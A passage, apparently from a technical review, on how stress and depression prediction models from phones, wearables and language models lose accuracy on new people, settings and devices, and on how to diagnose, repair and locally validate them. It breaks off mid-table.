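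*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same public data with a different split. Its test students were not in the training set but came from the same campus and years. The task was also different. Language models used a student's first score and phone data from two periods at least 50 days apart to classify symptoms as improved, unchanged or worse. Their balanced accuracy was 0.57 for depression and 0.43 for anxiety, where guessing would give 0.33. The best conventional models scored 0.46 and 0.42.

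The depression result is encouraging, but it comes from 124 students, so its margin of error is roughly ±9 percentage points. The first score also partly predicts the change, because a student who starts at 0 cannot improve and one who starts at 6 cannot get worse. A model that uses that score but no phone data would therefore be a better baseline than guessing. Ji and colleagues mixed the years, so their result doesn't show how the method would do in a new year or on another campus.

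The Korean study provides the clearest recent comparison of the splits because it applied them all to the same 282 students. The table shows the best AUROC for stress and the average of the best AUROCs for stress, valence (how pleasant a mood is), arousal and disturbance.

| Test | Stress | Average of four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same students, later data | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| New students, same year | 0.554 | 0.568 |
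| Another year | 0.525 | 0.542 |

These figures are slightly too high because Zhang and colleagues picked the best method for each label after seeing the test scores. Stress was the easiest of the four labels to predict for familiar students and the hardest for another year. Changing the year also changed the students, the number of prompts per day and some of the sensing, so the researchers do not attribute the last drop to time alone. For stress, most of the loss already appeared with new students at the same university in the same year.

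## Testing wearable stress detectors on new people, new stressors and daily life

Wearable stress detectors might transfer better than phone models because they measure signals everyone has, such as heartbeat and sweat, whereas phone models can rely on habits that some people don't have, such as going to the library. In some laboratory tests, wearable detectors do transfer better. But most of those tests measure how well a detector recognizes that someone is doing a stressful task, which is easier than detecting how the person feels.

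### Why the label is the task

Most wearable detectors use heart rate, skin conductance or both. Heart rate here includes its variability, the small changes in the time between beats. Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, activates the sweat glands. To train a detector, researchers record people at rest and then during a task that usually causes stress, such as public speaking or mental arithmetic. They cut the recording into windows, often 60 seconds long, and label every window from the task as "stress".

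The best-known example is the WESAD dataset, which half of the studies in Sathyanarayana and colleagues' review used. *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 15 graduate students at a Bosch research centre in Germany. The students read magazines for 20 minutes, watched funny videos for six and a half minutes, and took the Trier Social Stress Test. For the test, they gave a five-minute speech about their strengths and weaknesses to a panel of three, then counted down from 2023 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake.

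The best detector using chest sensors distinguished stress from non-stress with 93% accuracy in people left out of training. The best detector using wrist sensors reached 88%. Always answering "non-stress" would have given 70%. A detector using only breathing data also reached 88%, but Schmidt and colleagues warn that it may have partly learned to recognise speech, since the stress test was the condition in which participants talked.

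WESAD participants reported more anxiety after the stress test, but stress tasks don't always make people feel stressed. In *Efficient methods for acute stress detection using heart rate variability data*, seven people took the Trier test and the Stroop test, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. Anxiety scores rose for six of the seven after the Trier test, but nobody's score rose by more than one point after the Stroop test. The researchers checked this and did not use the failed sessions as stress data. In SWELL-KW, a dataset of 25 people doing office work, email interruptions and time pressure are labelled as stress, but participants did not report high stress in either condition, as Prajod, Mahesh and André (2024) point out in *Stressor Type Matters!*.

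Even a detector that kept its laboratory error rates could raise many false alarms at work. WESAD's best three-way classifier recognised 88% of the stress windows, but it wrongly flagged 2% of the windows from magazine reading and 11% of those from funny videos. (The class sizes show that the paper's table of errors swaps the true and predicted classes.) If a nurse were stressed for 36 minutes of a 12-hour shift, the detector would flag about 32 of those minutes. It would also flag about 14 of the other 684 minutes if they resembled magazine reading, or about 73 if they resembled funny videos.

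WESAD results also depend heavily on the analysis. Liu and Ning's (2026) survey of skin-conductance detectors, *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, found accuracies on WESAD from 65.9% to 98.6%. The lowest was for distinguishing three states. The highest was for distinguishing two, in a study that scaled its data and tuned its model on all participants before splitting them. Results also depend on how far apart the windows start. WESAD's 133,000 windows start a quarter of a second apart, so they cover only about 550 minutes of recording. In one study that Liu and Ning cite, starting a window every 30 seconds instead raised every algorithm's F1 score by more than 11 percentage points.

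### Changing the task or the people

Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, tried to detect which people felt anxious while all of them did the same task. They recruited 111 students at an institute in Bhopal, India, and analysed 102. The students wore electrodes on their chests and fingers and, in groups of three, each gave a 2.5-minute impromptu speech, joined a six-minute discussion and had a three-minute interview. After each activity they answered five questions about how anxious they had felt. Students who scored 15 or more out of 25 counted as anxious. About half reached that score for the speech and about a quarter for the discussion.

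The researchers also used WESAD and the Anxiety Phase Dataset, in which young adults in another country gave a three-minute speech. They built 3,348 models by combining six algorithms, 31 sets of inputs and 18 pairings of training and test data. The table shows the best results of the conventional algorithms.

| Training and test data | What changes | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Indian speeches for both | Nothing, and the same students appear in both | 0.82 |
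| One Indian activity, then another | The task | 0.57 to 0.65 |
| Indian speeches and foreign speeches, in either direction | People, country and sensors | 0.62 and 0.64 |
| Indian speeches, then WESAD | People, country, sensors, task and the meaning of the label | 0.74 |

The paper summarises the second row as 0.59 to 0.62 and the third as 0.62. At face value, performance fell by about 0.2 both with a new task and with a new population. If so, recruiting a wider range of people would not be enough to make a detector work in new situations.

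The 0.82 needs checking first, though, because it may come partly from identity confounding. Sahu and colleagues describe this as a test on the same participants. Their cross-validation kept the share of anxious windows equal in every fold, which does not ensure that each student's windows stay together. Each student had one label for the speech and four or five one-minute windows from 2.5 minutes of recording, so the windows must overlap. If a split by person gave about 0.6 for the speech, neither the new task nor the new population would have lowered the score much.

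The lower scores may also be too high, because each is the best of many. For models trained on the speech and tested on the discussion, the best of 155 combinations scored 0.62, but the average across the sets of inputs was 0.57, even with the algorithm chosen separately for each set. Only 26 students were anxious during the discussion, so counting each student once gives the 0.62 an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.75.

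### Whether the type of stressor matters

Sahu and colleagues found that models transferred no better between similar tasks than between different ones. Prajod and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after testing heart-rate models on four datasets. Models trained on WESAD were only 44% to 48% accurate on the SWELL-KW office data, where always answering "stress" would give about 62%. The WESAD models were 88% to 91% accurate on a public-speaking dataset and 74% to 78% accurate on mock job interviews. Because the models transferred to the interviews despite a different sensor and milder stress, the researchers concluded that the type of stressor matters most. The three datasets that transferred well all involved being judged by other people.

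The two studies used different labels, which may explain why their results differ. In the three social datasets, "stress" means talking to an audience or an interviewer, and "no stress" comes from quieter periods. A detector could transfer between these datasets by picking up the effects of speech on breathing and heart rate. The Indian students were all doing the same activity whether or not they felt anxious, so speech was a much weaker clue. Recording people while they read aloud alone would help show how much of the transfer depends on talking.

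The poor result on office stress may also be due to a weak stress signal in SWELL-KW. Even models trained on that dataset reached only 63% to 69% on new people from it. Prajod and colleagues also scaled each test person's data using minutes when that person was known to be calm. An app that worked this way would need a similar recording from every new user.

Earlier studies found losses from several kinds of change:

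- **A new sensor or stressor.** Mishra, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Physiological Stress Detection Models*, found that models based on electrical heart recordings worked on mental arithmetic in another dataset. Performance fell by 15% to 30% on data from optical pulse sensors. It fell by about 20% to 40% when the stressors included loud noises and ice water, even within the same dataset.
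- **A new study.** Benchekroun, Velmovitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Dataset Analysis for Generalizability of HRV-Based Stress Detection Models*, trained on 74 adults chosen to represent the French population by age and gender. On a second dataset, their models' F1 scores were still 12% to 14% lower than those of models trained on it.

Few teams could have trained on much larger samples at the time. The largest public dataset reviewed in *Generalizable machine learning for stress monitoring from wearable devices* (Vos, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) had 35 people. Combining datasets sometimes helps. One study in Liu and Ning's survey trained a model on four datasets and reached 85% and 93% accuracy on two others, but those two both used speech-based stress tests.

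### Four devices on the same people

Comparisons between datasets usually change both the device and the people. In *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) avoided this by fitting 35 American undergraduates with four devices at once. The students counted backwards in sevens, heard sudden loud noises and put their hands in ice water. The researchers tested the already trained models from the 2020 study, then trained new models on the students and tested them on students left out of training. The scores are AUROCs for the median student.

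| Device and signals | Finished model, arithmetic | New model, arithmetic | Finished model, all three stressors | New model, all three stressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar chest strap, heart | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Garmin watch, heart | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Empatica wristband, heart | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Empatica wristband, heart and skin | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
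| Biopac laboratory system, heart and skin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Training a new model helps to explain a finished model's low score. With the chest strap, both models scored 0.73 on all three stressors together. The heart-rate features didn't separate this mixture of stressors well from rest, so the finished model's low score wasn't due to its having learned from arithmetic alone. With heart and skin data from the Empatica wristband, the new model scored 0.95 for arithmetic and the finished one 0.72. Those data could be used to detect stress during arithmetic, but the rule the finished model had learned didn't fit them.

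That old rule came from Empatica data, so using the same brand of device doesn't guarantee that the rule will work on new data. Amin and colleagues suspect that the wristband's data quality varies between studies. This matters for the field because 18 of the 23 public skin-conductance datasets that Liu and Ning list from 2018 onwards include recordings from the wristband.

Results also varied widely between students, which the median doesn't show. For the finished model with the wristband's heart and skin data, the middle half of the students had AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.96 on the arithmetic task, so the model did worse than guessing for at least a quarter of the students. The Garmin watch did much better, and the researchers see strong potential for using it in daily life. But they tested it only in a laboratory, with ten minutes of rest as the comparison.

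### Leaving the laboratory

In daily life, no experimenter records when stress begins, so the labels have to come from the person's own ratings. The detector also has to distinguish stress from activities such as meals, meetings and climbing stairs, rather than from quiet rest. *A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress* notes that most automated stress studies use tasks that do not realistically simulate real-life stress.

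Liu and Ning tested the effect of such differences by holding out each of five datasets in turn. They concluded that ecological validity (how closely a recording resembles real life) matters more for transfer than complex models or adding datasets. Such tests are still rare. Nearly all of the 22 studies in their survey measured performance only within the dataset used for training, and together they used just 9 of the 26 public datasets.

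Laboratory data can still help train models for daily life. *How Laboratory Experiments Can Be Exploited for Monitoring Stress* (2020) reports that models trained in the laboratory did significantly better in daily life than models trained on daily-life data. The study attributes this to cleaner labels, because the researchers could check in the laboratory that people felt stressed. A few well-labelled hours may be more useful for training than weeks of careless ratings, but the result does not show that a model's laboratory score predicts its score in daily life.

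Stress is still hard to detect in new people in either setting. *Stress Monitoring Using Wearable Sensors* explains that one person's normal heart rate can overlap with another's under stress. In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors*, models trained on a person's own data did significantly better than models trained on other people, but accuracy was low compared with many other studies. Akre-Bhide and colleagues' 2026 models of momentary feelings did little better than guessing on new people. That result can't be compared with the Garmin watch's 0.97, which is for distinguishing arithmetic from rest rather than predicting what people say they feel.

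### Movement, caffeine and skin tone

Climbing stairs raises the heart rate without causing stress. Testing on WESAD cannot show whether a detector misclassifies such exertion as stress, because the participants sat or stood throughout and had to avoid strenuous exercise that day. Movement also degrades the signal. Prajod and colleagues note that it adds more noise to optical pulse readings than to electrical heart recordings. Amin and colleagues cite work in which the Empatica wristband lost skin-conductance data when its electrodes lost contact. A fair test includes brisk walking as a "non-stress" condition. The public dataset Structured-Exercise has 36 participants and covers both exercise and induced stress.

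Caffeine can affect heart rate and skin conductance. WESAD participants avoided it for an hour beforehand, but the body takes several hours to clear it, so some may still have had caffeine in their blood. Nobody was assigned to drink coffee or go without, so the dataset can't show how much caffeine changes a detector's output. On a ward, staff may drink more coffee on their busiest nights, so a detector could appear to detect stress when it is responding to caffeine. Recording the same nurses at rest on days with and without coffee would measure this effect.

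Skin tone could matter for watches and wristbands that measure the pulse with light, because melanin absorbs some of it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that movement matters. Amin and colleagues report their students' age, gender, Hispanic identity and year of study, but not their skin tone, so the Garmin's high median is little evidence that it works equally well on dark skin. Evaluators could use the same set-up to compare the watch's errors across skin tones, at rest and during movement. Its chest strap can serve as the reference because it records the heart electrically.

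WESAD also excluded people with mental disorders, chronic illness or cardiovascular disease, as well as pregnant women and heavy smokers. A hospital's staff will include people from all these groups.

### Changing one thing at a time

A leave-one-site-out test changes everything that differs between two sites at once. A test grid instead starts from conditions close to the original study and changes the person, stressor, device or setting separately. Suppose the hospital is offered a wristband detector trained on students giving speeches. Changes from the reference test are in bold.

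| Test | Person | Stressor | Device | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | New students | Speech | Original wristband | Laboratory |
| Person | **Nurses** | Speech | Original wristband | Laboratory |
| Stressor | New students | **Mental arithmetic** | Original wristband | Laboratory |
| Device | New students | Speech | **Hospital's wristband, worn at the same time** | Laboratory |
| Setting | New students | Speech | Original wristband | **A real seminar** |
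| Intended use | **Night nurses** | **Events on the shift** | **Hospital's wristband** | **Ward** |

The detector stays unchanged in every row. Participants rate their stress throughout, so the evaluator can score the detector against both the task and the feeling. The ratings also provide a label that stays the same in every row, including the last, where a night shift has no scheduled stress test. A detector that does well against the task but not against the ratings has learned to recognise when someone is giving a speech, not when they feel stressed.

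If the reference score is close to 0.5, the other rows can't show what causes a failure. If it is high, the evaluator compares each row with it and resamples people to calculate an interval for the difference. Where a score falls, training a new model under the new conditions helps to show why, as it did for the four devices. If the new model scores well, the signal is probably present but the old model's rule doesn't fit the new conditions. If the new model also scores poorly, the sensor may not pick up that kind of stress, or there may be too few people to learn from.

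The separate losses don't add up to the loss in the last row. The hospital's wristband might match the original on seated students but lose contact whenever a nurse lifts a patient, a problem that appears only when the device and the setting change together. Good scores in the first five rows therefore justify running the ward test but can't replace it.

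## Finding the cause of a drop and trying to repair it

When a model does well on its original cohort but badly on new people, the right repair depends on the cause. The team should first rule out a processing error, such as bedtimes stored in the wrong time zone, and a lucky original score. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.62 with 400 people in each test, the margin of error on the drop is about ±0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 57 people in each test, the margin is about ±0.16, so the true drop could be close to zero.

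### A fresh model as a ceiling

The next step, as in the comparison of four wearable devices, is to train a new model on labelled data from the new population and test it on people left out of training. If the new model uses the same features and algorithm as the old one, its score is roughly the best that any repair of the old model could achieve. If that score is close to guessing, the problem isn't caused by moving the model between populations.

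Adapting a model from elsewhere could not have fixed the low AUROC for Müller and colleagues' app users (0.57) or for new students from the same country in the eight-country study (0.51).

The ceiling can be too low if the team has few new people to train on. To check this, the team can train on a quarter, half and then all of them. If the score is still rising, more data would probably raise it further. The ceiling can also be too high if the fresh model has learned a shortcut of its own, such as relying on the local exam calendar.

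A ceiling also keeps the team from blaming the model when the new population is simply harder to rank. Suppose a model's predicted risks are exactly right, and that its log-odds follow a bell curve with the same spread s among stressed people as among unstressed ones. Then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A spread of 1.19 gives an AUROC of 0.80. In a group of more similar people, with a spread of 0.6, the AUROC is 0.66, although the model's risks are still exactly right. A fresh model with the same inputs could do no better.

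Debray and colleagues advise comparing the make-up of the training and test groups, which medical researchers call case mix, before interpreting a validation result. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* says that testing a model on people very similar to the training group measures its reproducibility, while testing it on different but related people measures its transportability.

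### Splitting one drop into its parts

Suppose a team trains a stress classifier at a residential university, then tests it on 400 students there and 400 at a city college. Half the students in each group are highly stressed, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

| Students | Number at the university | Number at the college | Old model, university | Old model, college | Fresh model, college |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
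| Live on campus | 240 | 120 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Commute | 160 | 160 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Work nights | 0 | 120 | – | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| All | 400 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The fresh model scores 0.74, so there is a signal at the college, and a repair could recover about 0.12 of the 0.18 lost.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to divide such a drop by cause. Their method compares the two populations only where they overlap, because nobody can say how the old model would have done at the university on a kind of student who wasn't there. It has four steps:

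1. Train a site classifier to estimate the probability π that a person comes from the new population, given the same inputs as the stress model.
2. Give each person from the old population a weight of π, and each person from the new one a weight of 1 − π. (If the two datasets differ in size, correct the weights for this.)
3. Calculate the old model's accuracy in each population, with and without the weights.
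4. Take the differences between the four results, in the order of the table below.

In the example, a third of the campus residents are at the college, so π is 1/3 for residents, 1/2 for commuters and 1 for night workers. After weighting, the university's 240 residents count as 80 people and its 160 commuters also count as 80. The college's 120 residents count as 80, its 160 commuters count as 80 and its night workers count as zero, so both weighted groups are now half residents and half commuters.

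| Students scored | Accuracy | Change | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, unweighted | 0.80 | – | – |
| University, weighted | 0.78 | −0.02 | More of the students whom the model already found hard |
| College, weighted | 0.69 | −0.09 | Concept shift among similar students |
| College, unweighted | 0.62 | −0.07 | Students rare or absent in the old data |

Half of the drop is therefore due to concept shift, and very little to the number of commuters. The cause of the last part is less certain. The old data can't show whether the model fails on night workers because their behaviour is unfamiliar or because the same behaviour means something different for them. Cai and colleagues also warn that the division between the first and last parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

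This method uses the average error, so it suits accuracy better than AUROC, which is calculated from pairs of people. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, propose a related weighting for ranking measures such as AUROC. It separates a drop caused by differences in case mix from one caused by a rule that doesn't generalise.

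Any such weighting requires the two groups to overlap, and the 60 students have so little in common with the hospital's night staff that nearly all the weights would be close to zero.

### Finding the relation that changed

The team compares how each input relates to stress among commuters in the two places to find the source of the 0.09. Suppose hours on campus after 6 pm have a correlation of 0.35 with stress at the university and −0.05 at the college. With 160 commuters in each place, the gap is more than three standard errors, but with 20 in each, chance could easily explain it. The team should make this comparison within one type of student, since a change in the mix of students can alter the overall correlation even if the correlation within each group stays the same.

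The relation may have changed because commuters at the university stayed late when they were behind with their work, while many at the college stay for evening classes. In that case the model lacks a variable, and adding each student's timetable might repair it.

Cai and colleagues tested this kind of repair on census data. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, deliberately leaving out education. It was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. A new model trained on West Virginia data with education included was right for 70% of people in Maryland. For phone data, the missing variable could be income or insurance status, because more movement went with less depression in some income groups and more depression in others.

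### Reweighting the old data

If most of the drop comes from the mix of people, the team can retrain the model with more weight on the training participants who resemble the new population. This requires sensor data from the new population but no labels. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medical models by weighting a logistic regression with a membership score.

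Another experiment by Cai and colleagues shows when reweighting can help. They again predicted employment, but used training data with too many people aged 25 or under, as a survey near a college campus might produce. When the data included some older people, reweighting raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. Reweighting couldn't help when everyone in the training data was 25 or under, because there were no older people to give more weight to. The researchers had to add data from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. These were separate experiments, so the figures don't show that reweighting is better than new data.

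Weighting the data can let a few people dominate the model. Weighted data gives roughly the same precision as (Σw)² / Σw² unweighted people, where w is each person's weight. If only 20 of 400 students commute and the team wants commuters to count for half, each commuter needs 19 times the weight of any other student. The 400 students then give about as much precision as 76 unweighted students, and one unusual commuter can noticeably change the model.

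Hiding the source of the data is another way to make two populations look alike, but it brought no benefit in the tests across universities. Cai and colleagues' analysis of satellite images suggests why. The method reduced the loss from unfamiliar images but increased the loss from a changed relation between the description and the label. Overall, it did no better than ordinary training.

### Pooling students with patients

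If the old data lack certain kinds of people, another study may have included them. The 2022 study by Adler and colleagues combined the 48 StudentLife students with 61 patients from CrossCheck, a study of people treated for schizophrenia or other psychoses in the New York area. The patients, whose mean age was 37, carried borrowed phones for a year and rated ten feelings and symptoms three times a week.

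Combining the two studies meant discarding much of the data. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, light and charging records had no usable counterpart in the other study. Only the questions on sleep, stress and calmness were similar enough across the studies for the models to predict the answers, and students had answered too few of the calmness questions. The researchers tested the models only on people with at least 30 answers, which left 51 patients but 15 students for sleep and 9 for stress.

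They tried 432 combinations of settings for each outcome and counted how many predicted significantly better than the average rating in the training data. If the models had no skill, about 22 would pass this test by chance.

| Outcome | Trained on one study | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' sleep | 24 | 67 |
| Students' sleep | 19 | 35 |
| Patients' stress | 28 | 86 |
| Students' stress | 9 | 16 |

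Across all the settings, pooling significantly reduced the error for sleep in both groups and for stress among patients. It did not significantly reduce the error for stress among students, the outcome that matters most here, but nine students are too few to rule out a benefit.

However, the lowest errors were about the same with and without pooling. Pooling mainly made it easier to find settings that worked. Across four outcomes with 432 settings each, only three results were significantly better than both the baseline, which predicted the average rating, and the same settings trained on one study. That baseline was also easy to beat because it didn't use each person's own average.

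Adler and colleagues tried to personalise the models without new labels by training only on the records most similar to each person's. This helped only with predicting patients' stress, and only when they used the closest 5 or 10 records.

Pooling can also introduce a shortcut: the model can predict stress partly from which site a person comes from. Among the people tested, 43% of the students' stress ratings were in the upper half of the scale, compared with 23% of the patients'. Anyone who pools data should therefore repeat the site-only baseline.

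### Asking each user for labels

A team can also adapt the model to each user, but this requires the user to rate their own stress or mood. The number of ratings depends on what the model has to learn. Learning someone's usual level takes only a few. If a person has given m ratings, the best simple estimate of their level combines their own average with everyone's, and the weight on their own average is

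m / (m + (1 − ρ) / ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person. With ρ at 0.6, one rating gets a weight of 60%, four get 86% and fourteen get 95%.

Learning how one person's behaviour relates to their mood takes many more ratings. A study needs about 85 independent ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Collecting them would take twelve weeks of daily ratings or more than a year and a half of weekly ones, though ratings from neighbouring days aren't independent. The published studies that report large gains from personal data also used long histories. In the eight-country study, half of a student's reports came to about 240 on average.

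*From Detection to Forecasting* (Gala, Sprigler and colleagues) found that general models can do better than models tuned to each student by updating them after each new answer. The data came from 121 participants in the College Experience Study who had at least 160 records each. The models predicted the next week's PHQ-4 score category for students left out of training.

| Model | Accuracy, general | Accuracy, tuned to each student |
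|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.777 | – |
| Neural network | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| Linear regression | 0.772 | 0.732 |
| Transformer | 0.753 | 0.752 |

Even the general models in the first, second and third rows received each student's last four PHQ-4 scores as inputs. Those scores contain most of the information about a student's usual level, so tuning had little left to add, and the result is weak evidence against personalisation. An app based on these models would also need a questionnaire from every user every week. The result applies only to this way of tuning. Gala and colleagues did not tune the best model, the gradient-boosted trees, because that type of model is hard to update one answer at a time.

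The large gain from personalisation in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, which used the same Dartmouth data, does not necessarily contradict this. Its neural networks received no earlier PHQ-4 scores, so the student's identity may have been their only clue to that student's usual score. They were also trained on the first 70% of each student's records and tested on later data from the same students. Both results are consistent with most of the accuracy coming from a student's past scores.

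The accuracy of 0.777 also doesn't show how poorly the models recognise severe cases. About 63% of the questionnaires were in the normal category, and the best general model recognised only 32% of the severe ones. For linear regression, tuning reduced the share of severe cases recognised from 34% to 8%. Gala and colleagues also trained models on one student's history alone. These were much less accurate for students whose scores varied, who are the students a counselling service needs the model for. The correlation between accuracy and how much scores varied was between −0.85 and −0.89.

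With personal adaptation, the app may therefore learn to repeat users' earlier answers. Adaptation also depends on people continuing to answer, and those who feel worst may stop first. The team should compare the tuned model's predictions with the user's last answer as well as with the usual personal baseline.

### Pretrained models and language models

Large pretrained models can work with fewer labels. Google's SensorFM, described earlier, is some of the best evidence that pretraining helps outside universities.

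Language models need no training on sensor data if software can present that data as text. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two fortnights of data and one earlier questionnaire score to predict changes in symptoms. The model analysed sleep, activity, movement and phone use in separate prompts, combined the findings in another, and in the last estimated how the student would now answer the questionnaire.

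This structure improved accuracy on the GLOBEM data. OAK-Mind had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 for depression, while four earlier ways of prompting the same language model had 0.30 to 0.36, about the same as guessing. On 40 participants in the College Experience Study, OAK-Mind reached 0.52 and the best conventional models reached 0.44, but this comparison is weak because the margin of error with 40 people is about ±0.15. The conventional models had only 290 training examples from GLOBEM and 93 from the College Experience Study, and might have done better with more.

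Both of these datasets come from American students. The language models in *A Comparative Study* were also tested on student data, but not on new students. Three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and the much larger GPT-4.1 all had a macro-F1 of about 0.44, against 0.58 for the best neural network. The language models did best when the prompt included a recent or similar labelled example. Such different models could have scored so similarly because they mostly repeated the example's label.

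Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, tested language models on 50 cancer survivors aged 30 to 77 rather than on students. The participants had reported their mood, whether they wanted to change how they felt and whether they were free to use support, three times a day for five weeks. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted these answers from a fixed summary of the phone data. In the other, it worked as an agent that could search the data, compare the day with the person's usual behaviour and look up similar days.

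| Balanced accuracy, without the current diary entry | Fixed summary | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Negative mood | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Wants to change how they feel | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Free to use support | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The agent's advantage is too large to be chance, but it may not come from better use of the phone data. The agent could look up a person's earlier answers about whether they wanted to change how they felt and whether they were free, and it scored highest on those two questions. Comparing it with a baseline that repeats each person's usual answer would show how much the phone data added. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the agent had access to more information.

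The test also covers only new people from the same study population. Both methods had access to labelled examples from 349 other cancer survivors in the study, and 90% of the test participants were women and 94% were White. The test included only moments when participants had answered the questions, although an app would be most useful when they hadn't.

These results make agents worth testing on new groups, and more capable language models may do better. But no language model can recover information that the sensors never recorded. Each *PULSE* prediction also took 30 to 90 seconds and about 88,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input. An app that uses an outside provider has to send that provider a detailed record of the user's life, and if the provider replaces the model, the team has to test the app again.

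### Narrowing the claim

The last repair is to narrow the claim about the model without changing the model itself. In the invented example, the old model is as accurate for campus residents at the college as for those at the university. The team could offer it only to campus residents, with a claim such as "This model classified high stress correctly for 88% of 120 students living on campus at one city college." That figure has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points.

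Limiting the claim to campus residents only works if the app enforces the limit. The app has to ask students where they live, withhold the score from those who live off campus, and ask again each term because people move. If the team chose this group after seeing the scores, it should also confirm the result on campus residents whose data it hasn't used.

In the example, narrowing the claim would leave 280 of the 400 college students without a score, including all those who work nights, who may need support more than most. This would spare them a useless score, but the college would still need another way to reach them. The hospital could not use the student model at all under this repair, because a claim limited to the population tested would exclude all of its night staff.

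## Deciding whether the model may be used

A model that still has a good AUROC when tested on new people may be unfit for use, because most of its alarms can be false where stress is uncommon.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80. In exam season, 400 of 1,000 students are highly stressed. The model flags 320 of them and 120 of the other 600, so 320 of its 440 alarms, or 73%, are right. Among 1,000 night staff at the hospital, only 100 are highly stressed. The model flags 80 of them and 180 of the other 900, so only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are right. If p is the prevalence, then

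share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

This share is called the positive predictive value. To keep it at 73% among the night staff, the model would need a specificity of 0.97.

Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, partly because sepsis occurred in just 7% of stays. At that rate, even a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would have been right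 in only 23% of its alerts. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

### How many people a local validation needs

A hospital can find out whether a model works for its own staff through a local external validation. The number of people it must test depends mainly on how many are needed to include enough cases, here highly stressed staff. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. If 10% of night staff are highly stressed, the hospital needs usable data from at least 1,000 people and ideally 2,000 or more. In Müller and colleagues' study, only about half of those recruited had enough data, so the hospital might have to recruit twice as many and would probably need partners.

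The number of cases determines how precisely the test can compare the observed number of cases with the predicted number. The logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of about

√[(1 − p) / number of cases].

With 100 cases and a prevalence of 10%, a model that predicts the right total could show a ratio anywhere from 0.83 to 1.20 by chance. With 200 cases, the range narrows to 0.88 to 1.14.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) describe these rules of thumb as only a starting point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. Their example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will get worse in hospital, where 43% of patients did. Estimating its AUROC to within 0.05 takes 347 patients, but estimating its calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949, of whom 408 get worse. In simulated tests with only 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model often looked badly miscalibrated.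 Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%.

The sample needs to be even larger when the predicted risks span a narrower range, as happens when a stress model gives nearly everyone a similar score, which some do.

### Whether the predicted risks are right

Evaluators first add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of cases. They then draw a calibration curve. To do this, they sort people by predicted risk, divide them into groups, and plot each group's average prediction against the share who were actually stressed. A smoothed curve avoids arbitrary group boundaries. The calibration intercept a and slope b summarise the result:

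ln[o / (1 − o)] = a + b × ln[r / (1 − r)],

where r is the predicted risk and o is the observed risk. Perfect calibration means that a is 0 and b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, as often happens when a model has overfitted a small cohort. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% means a real risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% means 25%.

A recent model ranks students well by their risk of depression or anxiety but estimates the risks themselves incorrectly. Mao, He and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*. They trained it on about 1,100 students at one Chinese university, then tested it unchanged on 1,468 students at the Shanghai Institute of Technology. It used questionnaire answers on topics such as social support, body image and sleep, and no sensor data. Students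 counted as cases if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or on the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire.

| | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
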